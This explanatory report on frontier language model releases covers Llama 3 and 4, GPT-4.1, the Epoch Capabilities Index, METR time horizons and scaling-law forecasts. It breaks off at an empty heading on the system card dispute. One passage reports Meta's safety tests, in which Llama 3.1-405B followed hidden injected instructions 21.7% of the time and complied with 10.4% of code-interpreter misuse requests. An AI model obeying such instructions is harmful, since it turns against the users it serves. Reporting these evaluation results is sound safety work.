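# Frontier language model releases from Llama 3 and GPT-4.1 to late 2026, and what their pace tells forecasters

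## How language models are released and how their capability is compared

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. The companies that build the strongest models include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta in the West and DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba in China. They release models in families, with several models under one name and number, such as Llama 3 or GPT-4.1, and newer versions follow within months. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, combines each model's test results into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). By 1 September 2026 it had scored more than 200 models, the earliest from February 2023.

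Forecasters plot each model's score against its release date, draw a line through the best scores and extend it. The frontier is the highest score reached by any publicly released model by a given date, and a record release is one that beats every earlier model in the series. The forecast's reliability depends on what counts as a release and what the score measures.

### From a training run to a product name

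Training has two main stages. In pre-training, the developer feeds the program trillions of words of text and code, and an optimisation procedure adjusts billions of internal numbers (the parameters, or weights) to improve its predictions. The resulting program can continue almost any document but makes a poor assistant, because it may respond to a question with a list of further questions. In post-training, the developer turns it into a product by training it on example answers, on people's ratings of its outputs, and through reinforcement learning, in which the program tries many answers and the procedure strengthens whatever led to the good ones.

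Reasoning models are trained with much more reinforcement learning, which teaches them to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first two, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. The method works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, and Epoch AI warns in *Have AI capabilities accelerated* that tasks with less checkable answers may not have gained as much. Users can often choose how long such a model reasons, so one release can have several scores. In the data behind Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 138.1 without extended reasoning and 142.5 with up to 32,000 tokens (fragments of words) of it.

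Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Most developers of closed models keep the figure secret, so outsiders estimate it. Epoch AI labels its estimates by confidence, and its *Changelog* defines the labels by 90% confidence intervals. More compute produces more capability, with diminishing returns. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) compared models of different sizes within three Llama families, where the training recipe stayed the same, and modelled capability as a linear function of the logarithm of compute. Their average slope implies that ten times the compute adds about two-thirds of the capability gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. They also estimate that better recipes reduce the compute needed for a given capability about sixfold a year, but the range runs from no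 reduction to fiftyfold, so the central figure is very uncertain. Whatever the true rate, compute alone is a poor guide to a model's capability once the recipe has changed.

One training effort usually yields several products. Developers build smaller models alongside the largest because smaller models are cheaper to run. They often use distillation, which means training a small model to reproduce a larger one's outputs. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 together with GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano. GPT-5 scores 150 on the ECI, GPT-5 mini 145.9 and GPT-5 nano 141.1.

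Developers also keep revising a model after launch. A dated snapshot is a frozen copy of one revision, with the date in its technical name. For example, "gpt-4o-2024-05-13" is the GPT-4o of 13 May 2024, and OpenAI issued two more snapshots that August and November. A point release, such as GPT-5.1, gets a new number within the generation. Neither label corresponds to a fixed amount of progress, so counting versions is a bad way to measure it. GPT-5.1 came out three months after GPT-5 and scored 149.6, which was no better. GPT-5.2 followed four weeks later and scored 153.3. DeepSeek-V3 gained four points between December 2024 and March 2025 without a new version number.

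### Who can use a model

Open-weight models give outsiders the most access. Anyone can download the parameters, run them on their own hardware, study the internals or train them further, and the developer cannot take the copies back. Few developers also publish the training data, so most of these models are not open source in the usual sense. The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences allow almost any use, Meta's own licence for Llama adds conditions, and some developers permit research but not commercial use.

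An API-only model is available only through an application programming interface (API). Outsiders send requests to the developer's or a partner's servers and pay for what they use. They see the model's outputs but never its parameters, and they can test it only while the developer keeps it online. When METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, revised its task collection, it re-tested only 14 of 33 earlier models, partly because developers had withdrawn some of the others.

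A few models appear first, or only, in a chat product such as ChatGPT, and researchers who want to run thousands of test questions on them automatically have to wait for an API. In a restricted release, the developer announces a model but gives it only to selected users. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview, and Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* lists an early version of it with a cybersecurity score but no general score. Developers also have unreleased models that they test and use in their own work. Outsiders learn about these late or not at all.

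### How the ECI turns test results into one number

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Any single benchmark can distinguish models only within a narrow range of ability, because very weak models all score near zero and very strong ones all score near 100%. Models have been improving fast enough to cross that range in a few years or even months. Two models from different years may also have no benchmark in common.

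Ho and colleagues dealt with both problems by placing models and benchmarks on the same scale. Each model $m$ has a capability $C_m$. Each benchmark $b$ has a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$. An S-shaped logistic curve, $\sigma$, links the three to the score:

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope sets how quickly the score rises with capability around that point.

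Epoch AI's *Methodology* works through two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. A model with an ECI of 150 is 4.6 points above that difficulty, so the curve gives it a score of σ(0.08 × 4.6), or 59%, on WeirdML and σ(0.21 × 4.6), or 72%, on ARC-AGI. A model at 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and about a quarter on ARC-AGI. A model needs about 35 ECI points to climb from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only 13 on ARC-AGI.

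The same curve can also convert a score into an estimate of capability, but this works poorly on saturated benchmarks. On ARC-AGI, a rise from 50% to 51% implies a gain of about 0.2 ECI points, while a rise from 98% to 99% implies more than three. One mislabelled question near the top of the range can therefore change the estimate more than a real improvement in the middle.

The benchmarks' difficulties and slopes aren't known beforehand, so the fit estimates them together with the models' capabilities. Ho and colleagues left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks, which gave them 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They then used a standard least-squares routine to find the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that brought predicted scores closest to actual ones. If one model was tested on benchmarks A and B and another on B and C, their shared results on B make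 all three benchmarks comparable. The calculation doesn't use release dates or training compute, so if capability scores rise in a straight line over time, that trend was not assumed by the method.

The equation does not determine the scale's zero or unit, so someone has to choose them. Adding ten to every capability and difficulty, or doubling them all and halving the slopes, leaves the predicted scores unchanged. Epoch sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, and 150 to GPT-5. A model with a score of 160 is therefore half as far above GPT-5 as GPT-5 is above Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

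### What the scores leave uncertain

Epoch publishes a 90% interval with each score. For the September 2026 data, it refitted the index to 500 random resamples of the benchmark results and dropped the top and bottom 5% of the resulting scores. In November, as Epoch AI's *Our latest work* records, it moved to a Bayesian model, which produces a probability distribution for each score directly. The two anchor models have no interval under either method because Epoch fixes their scores. Every other model's interval describes its position relative to those two.

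The intervals are wide compared with the gaps at the top. Claude Fable 5 led the September data at 162.5, with an interval from 159.3 to 165.8. GPT-5.5 Pro had 161.7, with an interval from 159.0 to 164.9. Calling Claude Fable 5 a record release is correct as bookkeeping, but the data barely separate the two. (Both have since lost the lead: by mid-November, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra topped the index.)

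Scores also change after publication, because every new result enters a joint fit. Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes these shifts as slight for models whose own data have not changed. The shifts can be larger when the model itself has new results or the set of benchmarks changes. Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 134.9 in the data behind *Interpreting ECI* and 140.6 in September 2026. Its gap with GPT-5 shrank from 15 points to nine with no new version of either model. Comparisons should therefore use scores from a single edition of the index.

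Comparing models this way also assumes that a single number can summarize their ability. This works fairly well. For benchmarks with more than 40 results, Ho and colleagues found that the fitted curves explained about 81% of the variation in scores on average. The errors follow a pattern. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and several did worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. A single number works less well when the comparison includes people. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* splits ability into four skills and finds that in summer 2026 frontier models were around the level of a skilled generalist on agentic work but still behind human experts on fluid intelligence.

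Some errors tend to inflate scores. Developers report some of the scores themselves and can pick the flattering ones. Epoch AI tries to offset this with its own tests and independent leaderboards. Developers can also train their models towards well-known benchmarks. Epoch sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. If so, the index understates how far those models trail.

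A more basic objection is that the spacing of the ECI scale depends on a modelling choice. Epoch says that a ten-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but replacing its logistic curve with another would enlarge some gains and shrink others. The essay *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues on similar grounds that neither the ECI nor its best-known rival, METR's time horizon, really measures AI capability, and that the two are the same picture with a transformed vertical axis. The objection seems right for claims such as "progress doubled". It matters much less for claims about which model came first or how many months another took to match it, because changing the spacing alters neither the order nor the dates.

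### METR's time horizon

The time horizon is easier to picture because it measures how long a task a model can handle. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed human experts on mostly software tasks and ran AI models on the same ones. For each model, METR fits a logistic curve to its success rate against the time a human needs. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

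A model's time horizon measures task difficulty by how long tasks take people. A model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes, and it does not necessarily have an even chance of success on each such task. GPT-5's horizon was initially about 138 minutes, but among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on roughly a third and always failed on another third. The horizon also depends on which tasks are used to measure it. After METR revised its task collection, GPT-5's horizon rose to 214 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

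The ECI and the time horizon agree fairly closely. When Epoch launched the ECI, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon, so linear growth in the ECI means exponential growth in the time horizon.

### The date on the horizontal axis

Both organisations' trend charts place each model at its release date. Epoch fits its line for reasoning models to 13 record releases, so a few dates strongly affect it, and some of those dates depend on what counts as a release. OpenAI gave some ChatGPT subscribers GPT-5 Pro in August 2025 and added it to the API in October, and Epoch dates the model's record to 7 October. Epoch finds that reasoning models gain roughly 14 points a year, so two months correspond to more than two points, while GPT-5 Pro beat the previous record by 0.3 points.

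Unreleased models are a bigger difficulty. METR examined Anthropic's internal data between August and October 2026 and estimated that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, measured on the benchmark index that Anthropic itself uses. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, which reports the model's safety and capability tests, had given 1.7. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed the difference to the unreleased models in its own data. METR's interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so the two figures are compatible. The shape of the curve may matter more than the difference between them. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that with public models alone, one could still argue that there was a single jump at Claude Mythos and the pace was otherwise unchanged,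 but that the internal models rule this out.

A company may release a model within weeks of finishing it, hold it for safety tests, give it to a few partners, wait for cheaper hardware, or release it early in response to a competitor. The chart shows only one date for each model, so whatever determined that date also affects any forecast based on the chart.

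## Llama 3: an open-weight family whose training was published

Outsiders can calculate Llama 3's training compute instead of estimating it, because *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the model's size, the amount of training text and the small experiments that led to both. Meta released this technical paper on 23 July 2024 together with the weights of the family's largest model, Llama 3.1-405B, which has 405 billion parameters. The published details make the family useful for checking how well compute predicts capability. Less than two years later, Meta released its next flagship line without weights, which shows that a developer's past openness is little guarantee of future openness.

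### How small runs set the size of the large one

A developer with a fixed compute budget can train a large model on a moderate amount of text, or a smaller model on more. Meta's budget was 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A run of that size is too expensive to repeat, so the team first looked for the best balance between model size and amount of text using models that took much less compute to train.

The team picked a series of compute budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²² FLOP and trained models of several sizes at each, from 40 million to 16 billion parameters. Within a budget, larger models trained on fewer tokens. The team measured each model's loss on text kept out of training. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over the text, so lower is better. At each budget, the losses form a U because the smallest models are too small to benefit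 from so much text and the largest haven't seen enough. The team fitted a parabola to each U and took its lowest point as the best split of that budget between model size and training tokens.

These lowest points fell close to a power law, where $C$ is compute and $N^{\star}$ the best number of training tokens:

$$N^{\star}(C) = A\,C^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = 0.53,\; A = 0.29$$

An exponent near one half means that parameters and tokens should grow at similar rates. With a hundred times the compute, a developer should use about eleven times the tokens and about nine times the parameters. Extending the law to 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP gave Meta a model of 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens. (The printed constants actually give about 10.5 trillion tokens. An exponent of 0.538 would reproduce Meta's figure, so the team probably calculated with more digits than it printed, although 0.538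 would normally round to 0.54.)

The flagship used about 3,800 times as much compute as the largest of the small runs, so Meta was extrapolating a long way. It had some protection against error because the U-shaped curves became flatter as compute budgets grew, so missing the ideal size by a little would barely hurt performance. Meta settled on 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens.

Anyone can check the compute from those two numbers. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for every token: two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. With $N$ now standing for parameters and $D$ for tokens:

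$$C \approx 6ND = 6 \times (4.05 \times 10^{11}) \times (1.56 \times 10^{13}) \approx 3.8 \times 10^{25}$$

The hardware figures provide another check, and they are consistent with each other. Meta used up to 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each performing about 400 trillion useful operations a second. At that rate the run would take at least 67 days. Meta also reports that 419 unexpected faults, most of them in the hardware, interrupted the job during a 54-day stretch of the run, but that the chips still spent more than 90% of that time on useful training.

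### Forecasting a benchmark score before the run

A developer who has forecast a model's loss still has to work out how many exam questions it will answer correctly. Accuracy is hard to extrapolate directly, because small models do little better than guessing on many benchmarks. But the probability they assign to the right answer may already be rising, so Meta used that probability as an intermediate step in forecasting accuracy.

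The team first used the small models to fit a straight line relating training compute to the negative log-likelihood of the correct answers, which is the loss on those answers alone. It then fitted an S-shaped curve relating that loss to accuracy. The small models covered only the lower part of the curve, so the team added the Llama 2 models, even though it had trained them on a different mix of data. With the two fits, the team could predict a model's score from its compute budget before training began.

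Meta shows the result for ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, and reports that the forecast only slightly underestimated the flagship 405B model. This is good evidence that the method can work, but the test was fairly easy. After post-training, the 405B scored 96.9% on ARC Challenge, and even the 8-billion-parameter model scored 83.4%. When scores are this close to the maximum, even a sizeable error in the log-likelihood changes the predicted accuracy by only a point or two. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions on which the 405B scored 51.1%, would have been harder to forecast.

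Bhagia, Liu and colleagues later tried the approach on more benchmarks in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024). They trained 16 small models with about 1% of the compute of the two models they wanted to predict, which had 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Their forecasts came within two points on four of eight benchmarks and missed by about four points on average. They did poorly on ARC Challenge, which Meta had forecast well, with a relative error of about 17% for both models. They found that benchmarks whose scores varied widely between successive checkpoints of a small model were also hard to forecast for a large one, and ARC Challenge was among the noisier benchmarks.

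The intermediate step may itself be a source of error. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, dropped it and modelled accuracy $Q$, corrected for guessing, directly from compute:

$$-\log Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

As compute grows, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero and accuracy approaches 100%. If α were 0.3, for example, ten times the compute would halve −log Q and raise an accuracy of 50% to 71%. In their comparison, this formula had a mean relative error of 2.0%, against 6.4% for a two-step method like Meta's. The two-step method often fitted the small models better but extrapolated less accurately. They attributed this to errors in the first step growing in the second. The direct formula's errors were larger on some tasks, reaching 9.7% on school mathematics problems and 13.4% on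 one programming test.

Bhagia and colleagues had also tried predicting accuracy in a single step, and missed by more than 30 points. Krajewski and colleagues probably got a different result because they used a different formula, left out runs that scored within five points of guessing, and predicted models with at most 6.7 times the compute of those they had fitted. Bhagia and colleagues predicted models with roughly 80 and 200 times the compute of their largest small model, and Meta predicted one with 3,800 times.

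Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed existing data in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* and found that benchmark performance closely followed a linear scaling law in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces simple formulas with a neural network that takes in the losses on individual tokens. Its average error on 66 tasks was 2 percentage points, 44% less than that of the usual logistic curves, but it correctly predicted which of two training set-ups would end up ahead only 77% of the time.

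So a developer who keeps the recipe fixed can often predict an ordinary benchmark score to within a few points, though the prediction is occasionally far off. But these results are about pre-training, and *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) points out that post-training can change benchmark scores substantially while pre-training compute stays the same. The later Llama models show how much a changed recipe can matter.

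### What compute explains in the Llama family

The table combines Epoch AI's capability scores from September 2026 with the training-compute estimates that Epoch AI published in May 2026.

| Model | Release | ECI (90% interval) | Training compute, FLOP | Confidence label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-70B | 18 July 2023 | 113.6 (106.0–117.5) | 8.1 × 10²³ | Confident |
| Llama 3-70B | 18 April 2024 | 122.6 (117.3–125.6) | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | Confident |
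| Llama 3.1-405B | 23 July 2024 | 129.0 (124.7–130.8) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Confident |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 6 December 2024 | 127.4 (122.7–129.8) | 6.9 × 10²⁴ | Confident |
| Llama 4 Scout | 5 April 2025 | 130.5 (125.8–132.0) | 4.1 × 10²⁴ | Likely |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5 April 2025 | 133.0 (128.5–135.0) | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | Likely |

Compute explains most of Meta's progress up to July 2024. Ho and colleagues estimated from models within the Llama families that each tenfold increase in compute adds a little over eight ECI points. Llama 3.1-405B used 47 times the compute of Llama 2-70B, which should have added nearly 14 points, and it scored 15 points higher. The close agreement is partly luck, because the intervals are wide, and partly circular, because the slope comes from Llama models. Still, the estimate leaves little of the gain to be explained by a better training recipe.

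After July 2024, higher scores no longer consistently go with more compute. Every later Llama model in the table used less compute than the 405B, but both Llama 4 models scored higher than it did.

Llama 3.3-70B is the most useful case because its design is so close to its predecessors'. It came within 1.5 points of the 405B with 18% of the compute, while the slope implies a gap of about six points. The intervals overlap so much that the exact gap is uncertain, but the earlier 70B versions suggest a real improvement. Llama 3-70B was 6.4 points behind the 405B, roughly what its compute would predict. Llama 3.1-70B, which Meta released alongside the 405B, scored 125.5, and Llama 3.3-70B added another two points. Llama 3-70B and Llama 3.3-70B used similar amounts of compute, so the gain of almost five points between them must have come from something else.

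Distillation is part of the answer, because Meta used the 405B to improve the smaller models during post-training of the 3.1 versions. In Meta's work on programming, training on data from a larger, stronger model significantly improved the 8B and 70B models, while training the 405B on its own outputs didn't help and sometimes made it worse. A small model can benefit from distillation only after someone has trained a large one, so the 18% figure understates the compute needed to create Llama 3.3-70B. A company starting from scratch could not have expected the same result from 6.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

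Better post-training probably explains much of the rest. Meta's procedure for the 3.1 models ran for six rounds. In each round, people compared pairs of answers, and the team trained a reward model to predict their preferences. The latest language model then generated between 10 and 30 answers to each prompt, the reward model selected the best, and the team trained the language model on those answers and on the human comparisons. Meta could improve many parts of this procedure without changing pre-training. The 405B was already available as a teacher in July, so its availability alone cannot explain the 70B's two-point gain between July and December. Meta credited newer post-training methods for Llama 3.3.

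Another possibility is that small models gain more than large ones from training on material that resembles the tests. When Meta added the training questions of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, to the final stage of an 8B model's pre-training, its performance on held-back questions rose by 24%, while the 405B model's barely changed. Meta left the training sets of common benchmarks out of this stage for the released models, but the experiment shows that a smaller model can easily close a gap on a particular test.

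Based on the dates, my best guess is that up to three points are due to the July changes, including the new teacher, and about two to later post-training.

We can't break the gain down any further using the scores. But they show why a law based on a training-compute threshold may treat two nearly equal models differently.

### What Meta disclosed and what it withheld

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that about half the training data was general knowledge, a quarter mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% text in languages other than English. It also details how Meta cleaned the data. Meta removed adult sites and sites with a lot of personal information, deleted duplicate pages and even duplicate lines, and trained classifiers on labels generated by Llama 2 to pick out good text.

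"The Llama 3 Herd of Models" does not name the sources of the training data, and Meta did not release the data itself. The model card for Llama 3.1 says only that the data came from publicly available sources. Outsiders therefore cannot search it for benchmark questions. Meta says a separate team collected the data and had strong incentives to keep benchmarks out. This is a sensible precaution, but readers have to trust Meta that it was followed.

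Two of Meta's safety tests measured uplift, or how much the model helps people do something dangerous beyond what they could do with the internet alone. In the cybersecurity study, 62 Meta volunteers, half of them experts, attempted one hacking challenge with only the internet and then a similar one with both the internet and the 405B model. The model made no significant difference to either group. In the other study, teams of two spent six hours planning a fictitious chemical or biological attack, some with Llama 3 and some without, and specialists graded the plans. Meta again found no significant uplift, but it does not report the number of teams, so readers cannot judge how small an effect the study could have detected.

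Other results were less favorable to the 405B model. It complied with 10.4% of requests to misuse a code interpreter, compared with 3.8% for the 70B, and attackers who hid instructions in its input succeeded 21.7% of the time. Meta also compared its models' refusals of harmful requests with those of competing systems, but it used internal tests and did not name the competitors, and it acknowledges that outsiders cannot reproduce those numbers.

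Meta released a separate filter, Llama Guard 3, which reduced harmful responses by 65% on average but also increased refusals of harmless requests. Because the weights are open, whoever runs the model decides whether to use the filter. The licence allows most commercial use, but companies with more than 700 million monthly users need Meta's permission. From version 3.1 on, the licence lets developers use Llama's outputs to improve other models if they put "Llama" in the new model's name.

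### Llama 4 and the move to Muse

Llama 3.1-405B came out about a month after Claude 3.5 Sonnet and scored one point lower. Llama 4 was much further behind when Meta released Scout and Maverick in April 2025. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had already scored 144.6, more than 11 points above Maverick. That comparison is a little unfair, since Gemini 2.5 Pro is a reasoning model and Maverick is not, but DeepSeek's March 2025 update of V3, an open-weight model without extended reasoning, also scored four points above Maverick.

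The Llama 4 models look better when measured against their compute. Maverick beat the 405B by four points with about a seventeenth of the compute. Scout and Maverick are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Scout has 109 billion parameters and Maverick has 400 billion, but each uses 17 billion per token, and only those count in the 6*ND* formula. Working backwards from Epoch AI's compute figures gives about 40 trillion training tokens for Scout and 22 trillion for Maverick. Scout thus used nearly twice the compute but scored 2.5 points lower, probably because Maverick has almost four times as many parameters to store what it learned.

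This figure also excludes the compute used to train a teacher model. Meta said it distilled Maverick from Llama 4 Behemoth, a model with nearly two trillion parameters that was still in training. Behemoth used 288 billion parameters for each token, and Meta cited more than 30 trillion tokens of training data. A full training run on that much data would take about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than the 405B model took.

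The launch also damaged trust in Meta's scores. The company advertised a high ranking on LMArena, a website where people vote between answers from two unnamed models. It had submitted an experimental version of Maverick tuned for conversation, not the one whose weights it published. The published version later ranked far lower. LMArena changed its rules and said Meta should have made the difference clearer. Meta denied a separate accusation that it had trained on test questions, and blamed uneven early results on faulty set-ups at the companies hosting the model.

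Meta never released Behemoth. Press reports in May 2025 said that Meta had postponed the model because engineers were struggling to improve it enough, and Epoch AI's September 2026 data contain no score for it. In summer 2025, Meta reorganised its AI work around a new superintelligence laboratory. Its next major model, Muse Spark, came out on 8 April 2026, and Epoch AI lists it as available through an API. Muse Spark scores 152.6, almost 20 points above Maverick but six below the record at the time. Versions 1.1 and 1.2, released in July and August, score 154.3 and 155.2.

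A forecaster who extrapolated Meta's record in July 2024 would have been wrong first about scale and later about access. The compute used to train Meta's largest open model had grown 47-fold in a year. Another year of such growth would have led to an open-weight model trained with almost 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP by mid-2025. Instead, the most compute-intensive open model Meta released in April 2025 used about a ninth as much compute as the 405B.

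Publishing weights was a business decision that Meta could reverse when its interests changed. The assumption that Meta would keep doing so had seemed safer because Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had argued at length in July 2024 that openness served the company's interests. A year later he wrote that Meta would need to be careful about what it released openly. Forecasters who treated the policy as a trend should have estimated the probability that it would continue, and lowered that estimate in the summer of 2025.

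The error turned out to be small for forecasts of open-weight capability in general, because Chinese developers had already taken the lead. DeepSeek-V3 had reached Maverick's score in December 2024, more than three months before Maverick came out. Muse Spark, whose weights Meta did not publish, scored 1.6 points above Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released with open weights twelve days later. That gap equals about six weeks of progress at the frontier's recent pace and is well within the uncertainty of the scores.

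Research on compute was hurt more, because Epoch AI's table has no training-compute figure for Muse Spark. Forecasters therefore cannot tell whether Meta gained those 20 points by using more compute or by improving its training methods.

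## GPT-4.1: an API-only release without a safety report

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025, nine days after Llama 4, and disclosed neither its size nor its training compute. It sold access only through the API and published neither a technical paper nor a system card. The missing system card led to a dispute over which models need one. The name can mislead anyone who charts releases, because GPT-4.1 came out more than six weeks after GPT-4.5.

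### What OpenAI put on sale

According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API*, the family has three sizes. The largest, GPT-4.1, cost $2 per million input tokens and $8 per million output tokens, while GPT-4.1 mini cost a fifth of that and GPT-4.1 nano a twentieth. All three accept up to a million tokens at once, compared with 128,000 for GPT-4o, and their training data run to June 2024.

OpenAI built the models mainly for programmers. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real faults in existing software, GPT-4.1 completed 54.6% of the tasks, compared with 33.2% for the November 2024 version of GPT-4o. OpenAI left out 23 of the 500 problems because they would not run on its machines. Counting those as failures lowers GPT-4.1's score to 52.1%, a small drop compared with its gain over GPT-4o.

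Other gains depend more on the scoring. On MultiChallenge, which tests whether a model keeps following instructions over a long conversation, GPT-4.1 led GPT-4o by 10.5 points. But GPT-4o also graded the responses, and OpenAI found that it often graded them wrongly. With o3-mini as the grader, the lead fell to 6.3 points. On GPQA, the graduate-level science test, a better method of extracting GPT-4o's answers cuts GPT-4.1's lead from 20 points to about 12. OpenAI disclosed both problems only in footnotes.

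OpenAI's claim that the new models beat GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini "across the board" was too strong. On ComplexFuncBench, a test of calling software tools, GPT-4o scored one point higher than GPT-4.1 in OpenAI's own results, and GPT-4o mini scored 38.6% while GPT-4.1 nano scored only 5.7%. OpenAI also compared its models only with one another. The Decoder pointed out that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February, reportedly reached 70% on SWE-bench Verified.

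The million-token limit also overstates how well GPT-4.1 could use long inputs. The model could find a single planted sentence anywhere in a million tokens. Graphwalks, a harder test, requires tracing connections through a network described in the text. GPT-4.1 got 61.7% right on inputs below 128,000 tokens and 19.0% on longer ones. Customers therefore had reason to doubt any answer that required connecting many parts of a very long document.

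In the same announcement, OpenAI said it would switch off GPT-4.5 Preview in the API on 14 July 2025 because GPT-4.1 offered similar or better performance on many key capabilities at much lower cost. GPT-4.5 still scored higher on several tests, including GPQA (69.5% against 66.3%) and OpenAI's internal test of following hard instructions (54.0% against 49.1%). Researchers had three months left to test GPT-4.5 through the API.

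### Version numbers and parallel product lines

The table lists OpenAI's main releases over five months, with the scores that Epoch AI published in September 2026.

| Release | Model | Reasoning model? | ECI (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 November 2024 | GPT-4o, third snapshot | No | 129.4 (125.0–131.2) |
| 17 December 2024 | o1 | Yes | 142.7 (140.9–143.7) |
| 31 January 2025 | o3-mini | Yes | 141.5 (138.6–142.8) |
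| 27 February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | No | 137.6 (134.9–139.4) |
| 14 April 2025 | GPT-4.1 | No | 137.5 (134.7–139.0) |
| 14 April 2025 | GPT-4.1 mini | No | 135.8 (132.1–137.5) |
| 14 April 2025 | GPT-4.1 nano | No | 130.9 (126.3–133.1) |
| 16 April 2025 | o3 | Yes | 147.1 (145.3–148.5) |
| 16 April 2025 | o4-mini | Yes | 146.4 (144.2–147.9) |

GPT-4.1 scores about the same as GPT-4.5 and came out after it, so the version numbers are misleading about both release order and capability. GPT-4.1 scores eight points above the last GPT-4o, a larger gain than "4.1" suggests, but almost ten points below o3, which OpenAI released two days later under a separate numbering scheme. In that scheme, o4-mini scores slightly below o3 despite its higher number because it is a smaller model from a newer generation.

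OpenAI was running two product lines at once. The GPT models answered immediately and cost less to use, while the o-series models reasoned first. A chart that joins all of the company's releases in date order therefore zigzags. On 15 April 2025, it would have shown OpenAI's newest model five points below the one from December, and a day later, a jump of almost ten points. Both changes came from switching between product lines, not from OpenAI going backwards or making eight months of progress overnight.

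Separating the product lines helps, but the measured rate of improvement still depends on the starting point. From the November 2024 GPT-4o to GPT-4.1, the GPT line gained points at a rate of about 21 a year. Starting from the first GPT-4o, in May 2024, the rate is between nine and ten, because the two later GPT-4o snapshots barely improved on the first.

Counting only record releases avoids most of this trouble. Among the models in the table, only o1 and o3 set a record for OpenAI, so GPT-4.1 isn't counted. Epoch AI's trend lines also leave it out. For simplicity, Epoch treats every model released after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, which wrongly includes GPT-4.1. This error doesn't change the trend lines because GPT-4.1 scored far below the reasoning record and would also have missed the non-reasoning record, by a tenth of a point.

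OpenAI continued to give very different models similar names after GPT-4.1. In spring 2026, it released GPT-5.5 and, twelve days later, GPT-5.5 Instant. GPT-5.5 scores 158.7, while GPT-5.5 Instant scores 143.6, which is lower than o3's score a year earlier.

Even a model's ECI can mislead a buyer with one particular use in mind. GPT-4.1 mini's ECI is within two points of GPT-4.1's and more than six above the last GPT-4o's. But the mini model completed only 23.6% of tasks on SWE-bench Verified, fewer than GPT-4o and less than half as many as GPT-4.1.

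### What a forecaster could and could not learn

OpenAI gave forecasters a release date, a price list and a long table of scores that outsiders could check by running their own tests. It did not disclose GPT-4.1's parameter count, its training compute, the sources or quantity of its data, or when training ended. Forecasters therefore can't use GPT-4.1 to study how much capability comes from compute, though they can use the Llama models for this.

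GPT-4.1's price is weak evidence of its size, which OpenAI did not disclose. OpenAI said the model cost 26% less than GPT-4o for a typical query and credited more efficient systems for running its models. A smaller model or a lower profit margin could also explain the lower price, and outsiders had no way to tell these explanations apart.

The June 2024 training data cutoff is slightly more useful, since it suggests that pre-training ended no earlier than that. But the cutoff is more than nine months before the release. Epoch AI's trend for non-reasoning models is about six points a year, so that gap represents almost five points of progress. Post-training may have continued until shortly before the launch.

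GPT-4.1's release date doesn't show exactly when its improvements reached the public. OpenAI said it had already worked many of them into the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT. Epoch AI's latest score for GPT-4o is from November 2024, so its chart shows the whole eight-point difference arriving later, under new names. Some of that difference had probably reached ChatGPT users earlier, through updates to GPT-4o.

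### The dispute over the system card

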